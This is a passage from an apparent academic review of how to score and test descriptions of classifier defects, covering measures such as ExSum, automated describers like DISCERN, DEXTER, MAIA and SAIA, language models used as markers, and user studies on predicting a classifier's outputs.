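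A description that is too narrow is penalized only slightly, because most concepts are rare. Suppose the right description is "snow", which appears in only 100 of 10,000 pictures, and a participant writes "snow with pine trees", which fits half of those 100. The pictures that don't fit now include 50 with snow, but these hardly affect the average of 9,950 pictures. The difference between the averages for pictures that fit and pictures that don't falls only from 70 points to 69.6. With generated pictures there may be no penalty at all, because the pictures "without snow and pine trees" may contain no snow.

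*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses separate tests to score descriptions of features in language models. One test generates new examples from the description and checks whether they activate the feature, which penalises broad descriptions. Another checks whether the description fits examples already known to activate the feature, which penalises narrow ones.

### Turning a claim into a rule

People seldom say how often their claim is supposed to hold. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), short for "explanation summary", proposes a framework that makes them specify this.

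The main example is a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. SHAP, an attribution method, gives each word a value for its contribution to an individual prediction. In one review, "memorable" gets 0.48 and "for" gets −0.02. A single review is not enough to conclude that the model generally gives strongly positive words a high value and ignores words like "for".

An ExSum rule has two parts: a condition $a(u)$, which is 1 if the rule applies to a word $u$ and 0 otherwise, and a range $b(u)$, in which the rule claims the word's attribution value $e(u)$ lies. Three measures describe its quality:

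$$\text{coverage}=P\bigl(a(u)=1\bigr)$$

$$\text{validity}=P\bigl(e(u)\in b(u)\;\big|\;a(u)=1\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-P\bigl(e(u')\in b(u)\;\big|\;a(u)=1\bigr)$$

Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often the rule is right about those words. For sharpness, $u'$ is a word drawn at random from all the reviews, so a rule is sharp if its range would seldom be right by chance.

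Zhou and colleagues turned the conclusion about positive words into the rule "words at least as positive as 'memorable' have a value of 0.48 or more". The rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%. If the range starts at −0.01 instead, validity rises to 90.4% because the rule is much less specific, and sharpness falls to 28.6%. About a third of words like "for" have values outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, so the belief about them also scores poorly.

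The researchers then simulated people who generalise from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. One approach started from a prior belief, for instance that more positive words should have higher values, and mostly produced rules with low validity. Another made a separate rule for each word, which was more accurate but produced over 500 rules after 30 reviews.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules of their own that together covered every word. On new reviews, the rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%, so a randomly drawn value would have fallen in the claimed range about 74% of the time. After about three hours of work with a purpose-built program, the experts beat chance by only about 15 percentage points.

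The same measures work for the husky classifier if the rule is about its answer instead of an attribution value. The rule "If there is snow, it answers 'wolf'" has a coverage of 29% and a validity of 80%. Replacing snow with "outdoor background" gives a coverage of 57% and a validity of 45%, and "pointed ears" gives 86% and 30%. Sharpness is 70% for all three rules, because the classifier calls 30% of all the pictures wolves. The validity of the rule about ears is therefore exactly what would be expected by chance. If a participant writes "it sometimes answers 'wolf' and sometimes 'husky' outdoors", the claim has a validity of 100% and a sharpness of zero.

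To use such rules in an experiment, researchers would have to ask people for numbers, such as how many of 100 snowy pictures the classifier will label "wolf". They should also prefer rules about outputs, because a rule about attribution values can be valid for the explanations but misleading about the classifier if the attribution method misrepresents it.

### Why association is not reliance

Comparing pictures that fit a description with the rest can't show that the named feature affects the model, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The classifier's rate of "wolf" labels is 35 percentage points higher for pictures with an outdoor background than for indoor pictures, but being outdoors makes no difference in itself, since the rate is 10% both for outdoor pictures without snow and for indoor pictures.

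Whether this matters depends on what the participant meant to claim. She is right if she described a slice ("it often gets huskies wrong when they are outdoors"), since the classifier does fail more often there, but wrong if she described a cue ("it takes an outdoor background as a sign of a wolf"). The words "outdoor background" alone could mean either, so the experimenters have to word their question to make clear which claim she is making.

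Separating the outdoor pictures by snow was easy because the example included the necessary labels. With real photographs, nobody can label everything that might correlate with snow. Huskies in snow may also be more likely to wear a harness, stand far from the camera or appear in bright light, and any of these could explain the 70 points.

For a better test of a causal claim, the experimenters edit a picture so that only the named feature changes, and run the classifier on both versions. If $W(x)$ is 1 when the classifier answers "wolf" for picture $x$ and 0 otherwise, the average effect over $n$ pictures is

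$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[W(x_i^{\text{with}})-W(x_i^{\text{without}})\bigr]$$

Suppose the experimenters add snow to 100 snowless indoor and outdoor pictures, and the number of "wolf" answers rises from 10 to 80. The effect is 70 percentage points, and the claim about snow is correct. If they replace living rooms with snowless streets, the number stays at 10, so "outdoor background" no longer gets any credit for being associated with "wolf" answers. Making pointed ears floppy also changes nothing. The experimenters should count changes in both directions, because opposite effects can cancel out. Adebayo and colleagues checked their planted defects with a test of this kind, the spurious score, which counts only changes towards the suspected class.

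It is difficult to change only one thing in a picture. Snow also makes a picture brighter, and the real husky and wolf classifier responded to any light area at the bottom. To separate the effect of snow from that of brightness, the experimenters could also try white sand, or snow at dusk. Editing can leave marks that affect the classifier's answer, so they also need a control edit of the same size, such as replacing old grass with new grass. Li and colleagues' program can edit pictures while it looks for a cue, but their final score compares separately generated pictures, so the score is weaker evidence about causes than a comparison of edited pairs.

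### Using the text to repair the model

When Lee and colleagues used participants' phrases to retrain classifiers, accuracy in the worst group rose on two datasets. This gain can serve as a score for a phrase. The score is practical because it measures how much a description improves the model, but it can be too high or too low.

A vague description can get a high score. For example, giving more weight to all outdoor huskies in the training data also gives more weight to those in snow, so the description "outdoor background" might repair the classifier almost as well as "snow".

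A correct description can get a score of zero if no training photographs match it, because there is nothing to reweight. In the original husky and wolf experiment, no husky in the training photographs had snow behind it. A participant who wrote "it fails on huskies in snow" would have been right, but her description would have been useful only to someone who collected new photographs of huskies in snow.

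### Giving the text to other people

An accurate description may still not help anyone who works with the model. Experimenters can test this by giving the description to new people and seeing whether they make better decisions. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran such an experiment with 225 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, though they wrote the descriptions themselves.

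Each participant did one of three tasks under one of three conditions: alone, with an AI's answers, or with the AI's answers and descriptions of its weaknesses. There were 25 people in each of the nine groups, and each person labelled 30 items. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide in advance where it would fail. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items of one type and one of five of another. The descriptions appeared next to items of these two weak types and gave the AI's accuracy on that type or how often it confused the two classes.

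| Task | Weak group (40% right) | Weaker group (20% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identifying birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

People who had the AI and the descriptions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from people who had only the AI in any of the three tasks. On the reviews and the birds, they were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but this is a less fair test of the descriptions because it also includes the effect of having an AI.

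The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, because they trusted an AI that was usually wrong. Those who also read the description avoided this. For the other five weak groups, the descriptions made no significant difference.

Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where relying on it was justified. The evidence for this is weaker, because the paper reports no significant difference on these items between people who had the descriptions and those who had only the AI. The descriptions also did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

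Scoring a description by how much it helps people can miss that the description is true. Every description here was true by construction, but most didn't measurably help. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without a description, so they had little to gain. The reviews had only two possible answers, so people could correct a wrong answer from the AI by reversing it. Anyone who did this whenever a review had more than three exclamation marks would have been right 80% of the time. But people with the description were not significantly more accurate on these reviews than people without it. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

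A poor result can therefore be due to the readers or the task. The experiment also made the descriptions unusually easy to use by showing them automatically next to the items they applied to. A reader given a participant's note saying "outdoor background" would have to remember it and decide when it applied. To score descriptions this way, researchers would need a group that received false descriptions, to check that any gain came from the content and not from a general warning to be careful.

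### Language models as markers

Scoring by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model to compare answers with a key. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from quiz answers and essays, not from descriptions of classifier defects.

Language models mark answers well when the key is a short fact. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two people and a language model marked 235 answers, given the correct answer and an incorrect one. The two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.917. The model's agreement with them was good but clearly lower, at 0.814 with one and 0.733 with the other.

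*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.957 for agreement between a person and Claude Opus 5 in marking 642 answers. All six disagreements were on answers from one model, which tended to state the expected fact and then retract it. Participants in a defect experiment may well do the same ("maybe the snow, but I think it's really the ears"), so the marking rule should cover such answers.

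Graders can still agree on longer answers. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) used free-text solutions to detective cases, and human graders gave them the same mark 88.6% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with the human graders 87.4% of the time, but the researchers had picked it from five versions because it did best in this comparison. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a small language model was about as consistent as people at matching answers to a reference. Its graders also checked whether each question had only one correct answer, whereas a question about what a classifier relies on often has several.

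Partly correct answers, such as "outdoor background", are harder to score. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. They agreed on 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" were counted as one mark, but on only 68.7% by a stricter count. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) likewise found that language models differed significantly from human graders on postgraduate medical answers, which could earn quarter and half marks.

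Agreement between a person and a model can also vary widely within one study. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a person and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked 1,238 answers on four criteria. The weighted kappa was 0.83 for one criterion and 0.10 for another, although they gave the same mark on the second 60% of the time. On that criterion, the person's average mark was 0.05 and the model's was 0.51. If a marker that generous scored a defect experiment, it would credit many people with finding a defect they had missed.

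Using several language models doesn't solve this. In *M-GATE* (2026), three models agreed with one another more (0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect) than with human raters (0.59 to 0.69). Some of that gap comes from inconsistency among the raters, who agreed with each other only at 0.67 to 0.72. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical upper limit for an automatic marker. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging the models' marks will not remove an error they share. It adds that models tend to accept wrong answers when they have no answer key, and to reject correct answers missing from the key when they have only a key. The second error would count against participants who found a defect that nobody had planted.

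Li and colleagues compared descriptions instead of giving each one a mark. They gave GPT-4 the answer key and two competing descriptions, and asked ten times per pair which was closer to the key. This works for comparing two methods, but it can't show whether either description is right, because GPT-4 has to choose between, say, "pointed ears" and "fur colour" even if both are wrong.

The scoring in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest to marking defect descriptions, because the texts it scores describe what activates a feature inside a model. People reread 100 descriptions that a language model had given a zero. Some were wrong, but others had been rejected because the marker made a mistake or the answer key was faulty, and some were better than the key. Experimenters who use a language model as a marker should also reread a sample of the descriptions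 it passes, since the Igbo study suggests that it may be too generous.

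## Descriptions written by machines

Language models can write descriptions of defects as well as mark them. In the trojan competition, TextCAVs produced words instead of synthesised pictures, but a person still had to work out the trigger from five words. Several programs from 2024 and 2025 produce a full sentence or report, such as "the model recognises pedestrians by the crosswalk". The user no longer has to notice the pattern or put it into words, but still has to judge whether the description is true and whether relying on the pattern is a problem, and decide what to do about it.

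### Two language models and a text classifier

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, describe the errors of text classifiers, such as one that sorts news articles by subject. Their program works as follows:

1. It represents each validation text as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and groups similar texts that have the same correct label. It keeps the groups on which the classifier's error rate is higher than its overall rate.
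2. A language model (GPT-3.5) reads the texts in a group and writes one sentence about what they have in common.
3. A second language model (Mixtral) checks the sentence against individual texts. The sentence passes if it fits more than 80% of the texts inside the group and fewer than 20% of those outside.
4. If the sentence fails, the first model sees which outside texts it wrongly fits and rewrites it, up to five times.

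One group contained articles about disputes over internet regulation. The first description was "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". In the final version, these issues are "debated", which Menon and Srivastava consider more precise, though few readers would notice the difference. Both versions describe the group but leave out which wrong label the classifier assigns and which words cause its errors.

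The program groups texts by meaning, not by error, so a group also includes similar texts that the classifier got right. This reduces the risk of the "giraffes behind a fence" mistake, in which a slice consists mostly of errors that have nothing to do with what the pictures share. But the groups typically contain only 10 to 60 texts, and a group qualifies if its error rate is at all above the average. About half of the groups would therefore qualify even if the errors were spread at random. The check by the second language model wouldn't detect this, because it compares the sentence with the group and doesn't use the classifier.

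Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture real weaknesses. The classifier misclassified the texts closest in meaning to the descriptions more often than randomly chosen texts. However, it did even worse on the texts it was least certain about, which can be found without any description. Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to generate 1,000 new training texts for the news classifier, which raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4%. Texts generated from unrefined descriptions raised it to 81.0%, and texts generated from examples alone raised it to 80.7%. Refining the descriptions therefore seems to have helped, at least for this dataset.

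### Descriptions against examples

In the test with people, 24 workers on Prolific saw either example texts from a group with many errors or the program's description of that group. They then judged whether each of six new texts had the same characteristics. To make this harder, the experimenters chose texts from outside the group that closely resembled at least one text in it.

| | Example texts | Description |
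|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Time | 185 seconds | 177 seconds |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.00 | 3.83 |

Menon and Srivastava report that people understood the classifier's biases over 25% better with descriptions, a relative improvement that corresponds to 16.7 percentage points. The paper marks only the difference in helpfulness as statistically significant, and only marginally. The percentages would fit two groups of 12 people, with 57 and 45 correct judgements out of 72 in each group. If all these judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But each person made six of them, so the evidence is weaker than that.

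The task also doesn't fully measure whether participants understand a bias. A participant who reads that a group is about internet regulation can sort new articles by topic without knowing that a classifier exists. Menon and Srivastava compare the task to a prediction test, but participants didn't have to predict the classifier's output. A classifier can be right about some texts even in its bad groups, where the median error rate was 73% for the tweets about COVID.

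The descriptions had another advantage, because the program had already rewritten them until a language model could use them to separate texts inside the group from texts outside it, and people were then given almost the same task. The result is good evidence that a sentence can convey what a group has in common better than a handful of examples can. It doesn't show that readers know how the classifier goes wrong, which would take a different test.

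### A written report on an image classifier

*DEXTER* produces a report on an image classifier without using any of its training data. It starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". BERT, an older language model, fills in the blanks, and an image generator draws the result. The program then adjusts a list of numbers that influences BERT's choice of words, so that the classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows the target class. It minimises

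$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_c(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log s_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class $c$ given the generated picture $x$, and $s_i(y_i)$ is BERT's probability for the word $y_i$ in blank $i$. The program chooses as $y_i$ the word that has led to the best average result so far. The second term is necessary because the classifier's signal becomes too weak to guide the search on its own after passing back through the image generator.

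The words alone can be informative. For a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, the program found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words names a bird. In the *Clarify* experiment, people had looked at the mistakes of a classifier with the same defect and come up with similar words, such as "forest" and "trees".

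For a full report, the program generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and a second instance turns the captions into a report, which must include a conclusion about whether the class is biased.

The researchers checked whether such reports name things that affect the classifier. They took the main visual cue from the report on each of 30 ImageNet classes, added it to the prompt "a picture of a [class]", and generated 100 pictures. The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For rifles, the cue was "individuals in dark clothing", and the share fell by 17 percentage points.

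Part of the gain could come from the image generator, which may draw a space bar or a puck more recognisably when it gets a longer prompt. However, prompts that ChatGPT wrote for the same classes did slightly worse than the class name alone (59.9%), so extra detail doesn't always help.

### Rating a report when the answer is known

To test the reports on a planted defect, the researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. One was trained on data in which men were overrepresented in the younger class and women in the older class, and the other on balanced data. The program wrote a report on each class for each classifier, and 100 Mechanical Turk workers rated all four reports from 1 to 5.

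| Average rating | Trained with gender bias | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Report on ages 20 to 29 | 4.20 | 3.89 |
| Report on ages 50 to 59 | 4.10 | 3.88 |

These ratings are good, but the workers hadn't found anything themselves. They read in the question whether the classifier had a gender bias and, for the biased younger class, that men were overrepresented. They then rated how accurately the report identified this. Anyone who saw a reference to male subjects in the report could rate it highly without learning anything new about the classifier.

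The report on the biased younger class lists a possible bias in skin tone, then one in facial features, and finally a "slight focus" on male subjects, which was the planted bias. Readers who didn't know which bias was planted would have had a different task, with three suspicions to consider. The report still received the highest average rating. The other two suspicions may be false alarms, but nobody tested whether skin tone or facial features affected the classifier.

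Swapping the reports would have been a useful control. If workers had also rated the balanced classifier's report about 4 when told that it described the biased one, the ratings would mean very little. To test whether workers could find defects, the researchers could have withheld the answer and asked what each classifier relied on, though workers could still have answered correctly by copying the report's conclusion.

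### Programs that run experiments

*DISCERN* and *DEXTER* follow a fixed sequence of steps. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) instead describes MAIA, a program that uses GPT-4V, a language model that can read text and images, to decide which experiments to run. MAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet pictures that most strongly activate part of a network, generate new pictures, and edit existing ones. After each experiment, it revises its hypothesis and writes code for the next experiment. For example, if a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can test it with generated pictures of a pet and a child wearing one. To limit confirmation bias, it can ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't been given the hypothesis, to describe the pictures.

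Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three image networks. Human experts, using the same tools, also described a quarter of these units. A language model turned every description into seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated pictures. The descriptions from MAIA, the experts and MILAN, an older labelling program, yielded 42 prompts per unit. For each description, another language model then selected the seven prompts that fitted best and the seven that fitted worst. The researchers measured the unit's response to the resulting pictures.

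Pooling the prompts helps expose descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one description mentions only trains. The pictures treated as unrelated to that description may then include dogs, from the prompts of a better description, and the unit may respond strongly to them. This works only if a description from at least one of the three sources mentions dogs.

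MAIA's descriptions predicted the units' responses better than MILAN's, and often about as well as the experts' did. The comparison covers how well people and software write descriptions, but it doesn't test what anyone learned from reading them. Most single units also aren't defects. MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples.

### Testing the description before accepting it

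Li and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2025 with SAIA, a successor that tests its own conclusions. It works in rounds:

1. The program, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes features that a classifier might rely on and tests them with generated and edited pictures until it reaches a conclusion.
2. It tests this conclusion on two sets of new pictures, one that should score high and one that should score low.
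3. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the program looks at the pictures that contradict its conclusion and starts another round.

In one case, the system's first hypothesis was that a classifier gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the system revised the hypothesis. Runs can last up to ten rounds, but most end after two to four.

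To test the program, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted reliance of 18 types, such as a bus detector that prefers red buses. They didn't train these models on biased data. Each one combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. The paper describes $\alpha$ as a discount that makes the reliance stronger as it increases, so the score is presumably

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{if the object has the attribute}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

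where $O(x)$ is the object detector's score. Pictures without the object get a low random score. If a detector gives two buses 0.8 each and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the red bus keeps its 0.8 and the blue one falls to 0.08.

This method gives a clear answer key and lets researchers adjust the fault's strength, neither of which biased training data can guarantee. But the fault is a rule added from outside, so it may be tidier than one a network learns. The answer key also depends on the second network, because a detector described as relying on beaches actually relies on whatever that network classifies as a beach.

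SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of testing. They also predicted them better than descriptions from MILAN, from a MAIA-style program with the same tools, and from the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs. SAIA has an advantage over the first two because it selects its conclusions with nearly the same test that the researchers used to score them. The best of the ten runs is a fairer comparison, because the researchers also selected it by how well it predicted the scores.

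SAIA had a modest advantage when GPT-4 compared descriptions with the answer key. For strong reliance ($\alpha$ = 0.9), GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competitor, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA did worse on unusual defects, such as a tie detector that prefers women. Li and colleagues suspect that the expectations of SAIA's language model limit which hypotheses it considers.

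Models that relied on two attributes were harder to describe. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both at once, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. The MAIA-style program never found both. These rates are rough because there were so few models.

The researchers also applied SAIA to widely used models. According to its reports, YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers. The researchers then checked the reports on real photographs. The average score for pedestrians was 0.49 in photographs with a crosswalk and 0.07 in those without, compared with 0.54 and 0.33 in generated pictures. For CLIP and wine glasses, the difference between scores with and without the attribute was 0.06 in generated pictures and 0.01 in photographs. The difference had the same sign in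 every case, but generated pictures can misrepresent how much a cue matters.

Later work also uses such agents for routine labelling. *AnyBottle* (2026) has a version of MAIA label individual visual concepts and asks it for a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### Which comparisons researchers have run

A user could look for a defect unaided, use an explanation such as an attribution map, or read a finished description. The experiments cover only parts of this comparison:

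| What researchers compared | Experiment | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain examples and explanations | Sixt and colleagues | Marked the attributes that a network used |
| Grouped examples and a machine's description | Menon and Srivastava | Matched new texts to a group |
| An AI's answers with and without the researchers' own descriptions | Cabrera and colleagues | Labelled reviews and images |

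None of these experiments gave an explanation to one group and a finished description to another. In the experiment in the second row, even the people without a description had help, because the program had already grouped the texts for them.

To compare the three conditions directly, researchers would randomly assign people to them and ask everyone to predict the classifier's output for the same new pictures. Asking them to name the cue would be pointless, because people with the description could copy it. The pictures should separate the cue from what usually appears with it, for example by showing pedestrians on an empty road and crosswalks without pedestrians.

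### Reading against finding

Researchers who build these programs have two aims, and a program can achieve one without the other. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, the project page for MAIA, describes the aim as building tools that help users understand models. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham describes the goal as "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". Such a system could find and even repair a defect without any person understanding it. Whether users also understand the model better depends on what they learn from the system's conclusions.

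On one view, a correct description that people can use gives them understanding. Most of what people know about complicated machines comes from the work of others, and nobody expects a driver to rediscover why brakes fail when wet. An engineer who reads that a detector relies on crosswalks can predict that it will miss people who cross elsewhere, collect suitable training pictures, and decide against using it on country roads. If she does all this correctly, it seems arbitrary to deny that she understands the defect only because a program found it. Studying the pictures oneself does not guarantee a correct description either. Students did so in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, and more than a quarter of their checked descriptions of Domino's slices were wrong.

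The opposing view is that readers have only adopted a conclusion they can't check. One of Li and colleagues' models responded to benches that were wooden or at a beach. SAIA described the model's preference as "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". This is wrong but sounds specific and plausible, so a reader would repeat it as confidently as a correct description. She would then expect the model to give a low score to a plain wooden bench in a station, but it gives a full score. Someone who had worked through the pictures herself might have seen a counterexample, or at least known how few pictures supported the conclusion.

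This objection is strongest when the reader has only the text, like the people who rated *DEXTER*'s reports. A reader with access to the classifier can often check a description more easily than she could find one. The reader of the bench description could try a few pictures of wooden benches indoors and would soon see that something was wrong. She should choose the pictures herself, because the program's own test pictures can leave out the same cases that it overlooks. Li and colleagues noticed that their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. This made the cue harder to isolate for a detector that relied on men, and SAIA needed more rounds.

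Checking shows whether the model relies on crosswalks, and Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the model to judge whether it should. A crosswalk is a reasonable clue that pedestrians are near, so relying on it is a defect only if the detector misses people where there is no crosswalk. To decide how much those misses matter, the engineer needs to know where the cars will drive, which no description of the classifier contains.

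The two views also lead to different experiments. To study how to protect users from a defect, it makes sense to give them the description and measure their decisions. But if the experiment tests whether an explanation method reveals defects that nobody knows about, giving people the description removes the task it is supposed to measure, which is finding the defect.

An experiment could test the objection by giving people both true and false descriptions, all equally fluent, and a limited number of chances to run the classifier on pictures of their choice. If they accepted the false descriptions as often as the true ones, their correct answers about the true ones would show only that they had trusted the program. If they rejected most of the false ones and corrected some of them, it would be hard to argue that they were just repeating what they had read.

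## What passing or failing shows about understanding

A participant who writes "it answers 'wolf' when there is snow" has named the defect of the classifier that tells huskies from wolves. She may have worked it out from the explanations, guessed it, or copied it from an existing description. Even if she worked it out, she may not know what the classifier will do with a wolf on grass. A participant who doesn't mention snow may have correctly read an explanation that was itself bad.

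Several definitions of understanding separate knowing a fact from being able to use it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how"), both of which come in degrees. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition by Speith and colleagues, under which people understand something if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it. If naming the cue counts as such an ability, anyone who names the snow understands the classifier by this definition. That is too generous for deciding whether someone can use the classifier safely. It would be more cautious to conclude only that the person has this one ability and to test the others separately, starting with the ability to predict the classifier's answers.

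### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues say that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output. Besides the biased husky and wolf classifier, they tested this on two other networks, with about 240 people per task. One assigned leaves to two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins or the leaf's edge. The other was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

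Each person went through the following steps:

1. In the training phase, she studied five images with the network's predictions. Depending on her group, she also saw an attribution map for each image.
2. In the test phase, she predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. She could look back at the five training images, so she didn't have to memorise them.
3. She repeated both phases twice with new images.

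The researchers left the maps out of the test phase because a map can reveal the answer. If a method marked the left side of every "wolf" and the right side of every "husky", people could predict the network's answers perfectly without learning anything about the network. For the two animal tasks, they also chose images so that the network was wrong half the time. Someone who named the animal in the picture would therefore score 50%.

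They measured the benefit of an explanation method as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same images without explanations. For Grad-CAM on the husky task, the ratio after the last session was 84.1/62.9, or 1.34.

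The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last session. An asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no explanation over all three sessions.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4* | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3* | 58.3 |
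| SmoothGrad | 78.0* | 86.3* | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1* | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1* | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

Attribution maps helped people predict the biased classifier and the leaf network, but no method significantly helped with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both of the first two tasks. The ratio makes its benefit look smaller for leaves, partly because people were good at predicting the leaf network without help. But people made about 41% fewer errors with SmoothGrad in the last husky session and 36% fewer in the last leaf session.

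The uninformative map marks conspicuous parts of the picture without using the network. Colin and colleagues conclude from this condition that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their evidence is weak, because people with uninformative maps did slightly better on the leaves than people with no explanation, and the fox task showed no significant differences between conditions.

### Why the maps didn't help with the foxes

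Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure and found little support for two of them. Measures of faithfulness, which test whether the maps marked pixels that mattered to the network, didn't explain the failure. Complexity didn't seem to explain it either, because the maps for the foxes were not noticeably more complex than those for the other tasks.

The third explanation, which the researchers favour, is that attribution maps show *where* the important part of a picture is but not *what* about it matters. People can see that the ground is snowy when a map marks the ground under a wolf, but when it marks a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' width, shape or colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. The regions scored 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38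 to 0.41 for the foxes, with higher scores meaning more alike.

The leaves fit this account less well. Regions marked by Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 there, slightly higher than for any method on the foxes, yet Integrated Gradients significantly helped people predict the leaf network. So high similarity alone doesn't make a map useless. The three tasks also differ in other ways, and the fox network's mistakes may not have followed a rule that anyone could learn from 15 pictures. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants what to look for in the ears. If their predictions improved, the missing "what" was at least part of the problem.

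The size of the cue also seems to matter. Gradient was one of the two weakest methods for the snow but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that Gradient breaks up a large area such as snow into scattered specks, while Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to show a leaf's veins. A defect experiment with only one cue could therefore rank the methods in an order that another cue would reverse.

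Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes more broadly from user tests that attribution maps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel also worked on the fox experiment, so this isn't independent confirmation. It does suggest that success with the snow is a poor guide to how well people would understand an ordinary network.

### Naming a cue and predicting an output

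An invented example shows how the two abilities can come apart. A classifier answers "wolf" if the ground is pale and "husky" if it is dark. In all the pictures that participants study, the pale ground is snow, and the animals on snow are further from the camera and look smaller. Ana concludes that the classifier relies on snow. Ben concludes that it calls small animals wolves. They then predict its answers for 30 new pictures:

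| New pictures | Classifier | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small animals on snow | Wolf | Wolf | Wolf |
| 5 large animals on dark ground | Husky | Husky | Husky |
| 5 small animals on pale sand | Wolf | *Husky* | Wolf |
| 5 large animals on dark ground, with snowy mountains behind | Husky | *Wolf* | Husky |
| 5 large animals on snow | Wolf | Wolf | *Husky* |
| 5 small animals on dark ground | Husky | Husky | *Wolf* |

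On the first 20 pictures, Ben gets all 20 right and Ana gets only 10, although Ana named the snow and Ben named something that has no effect. Over all 30 pictures, they both get 20 right, so the total can't show which of them has found the defect, but the results for each type of picture can.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people about a network that detected everyday objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants looked at 12 similar examples, listed features they thought the network responded to, and predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse. Half of them saw attribution maps for the examples.

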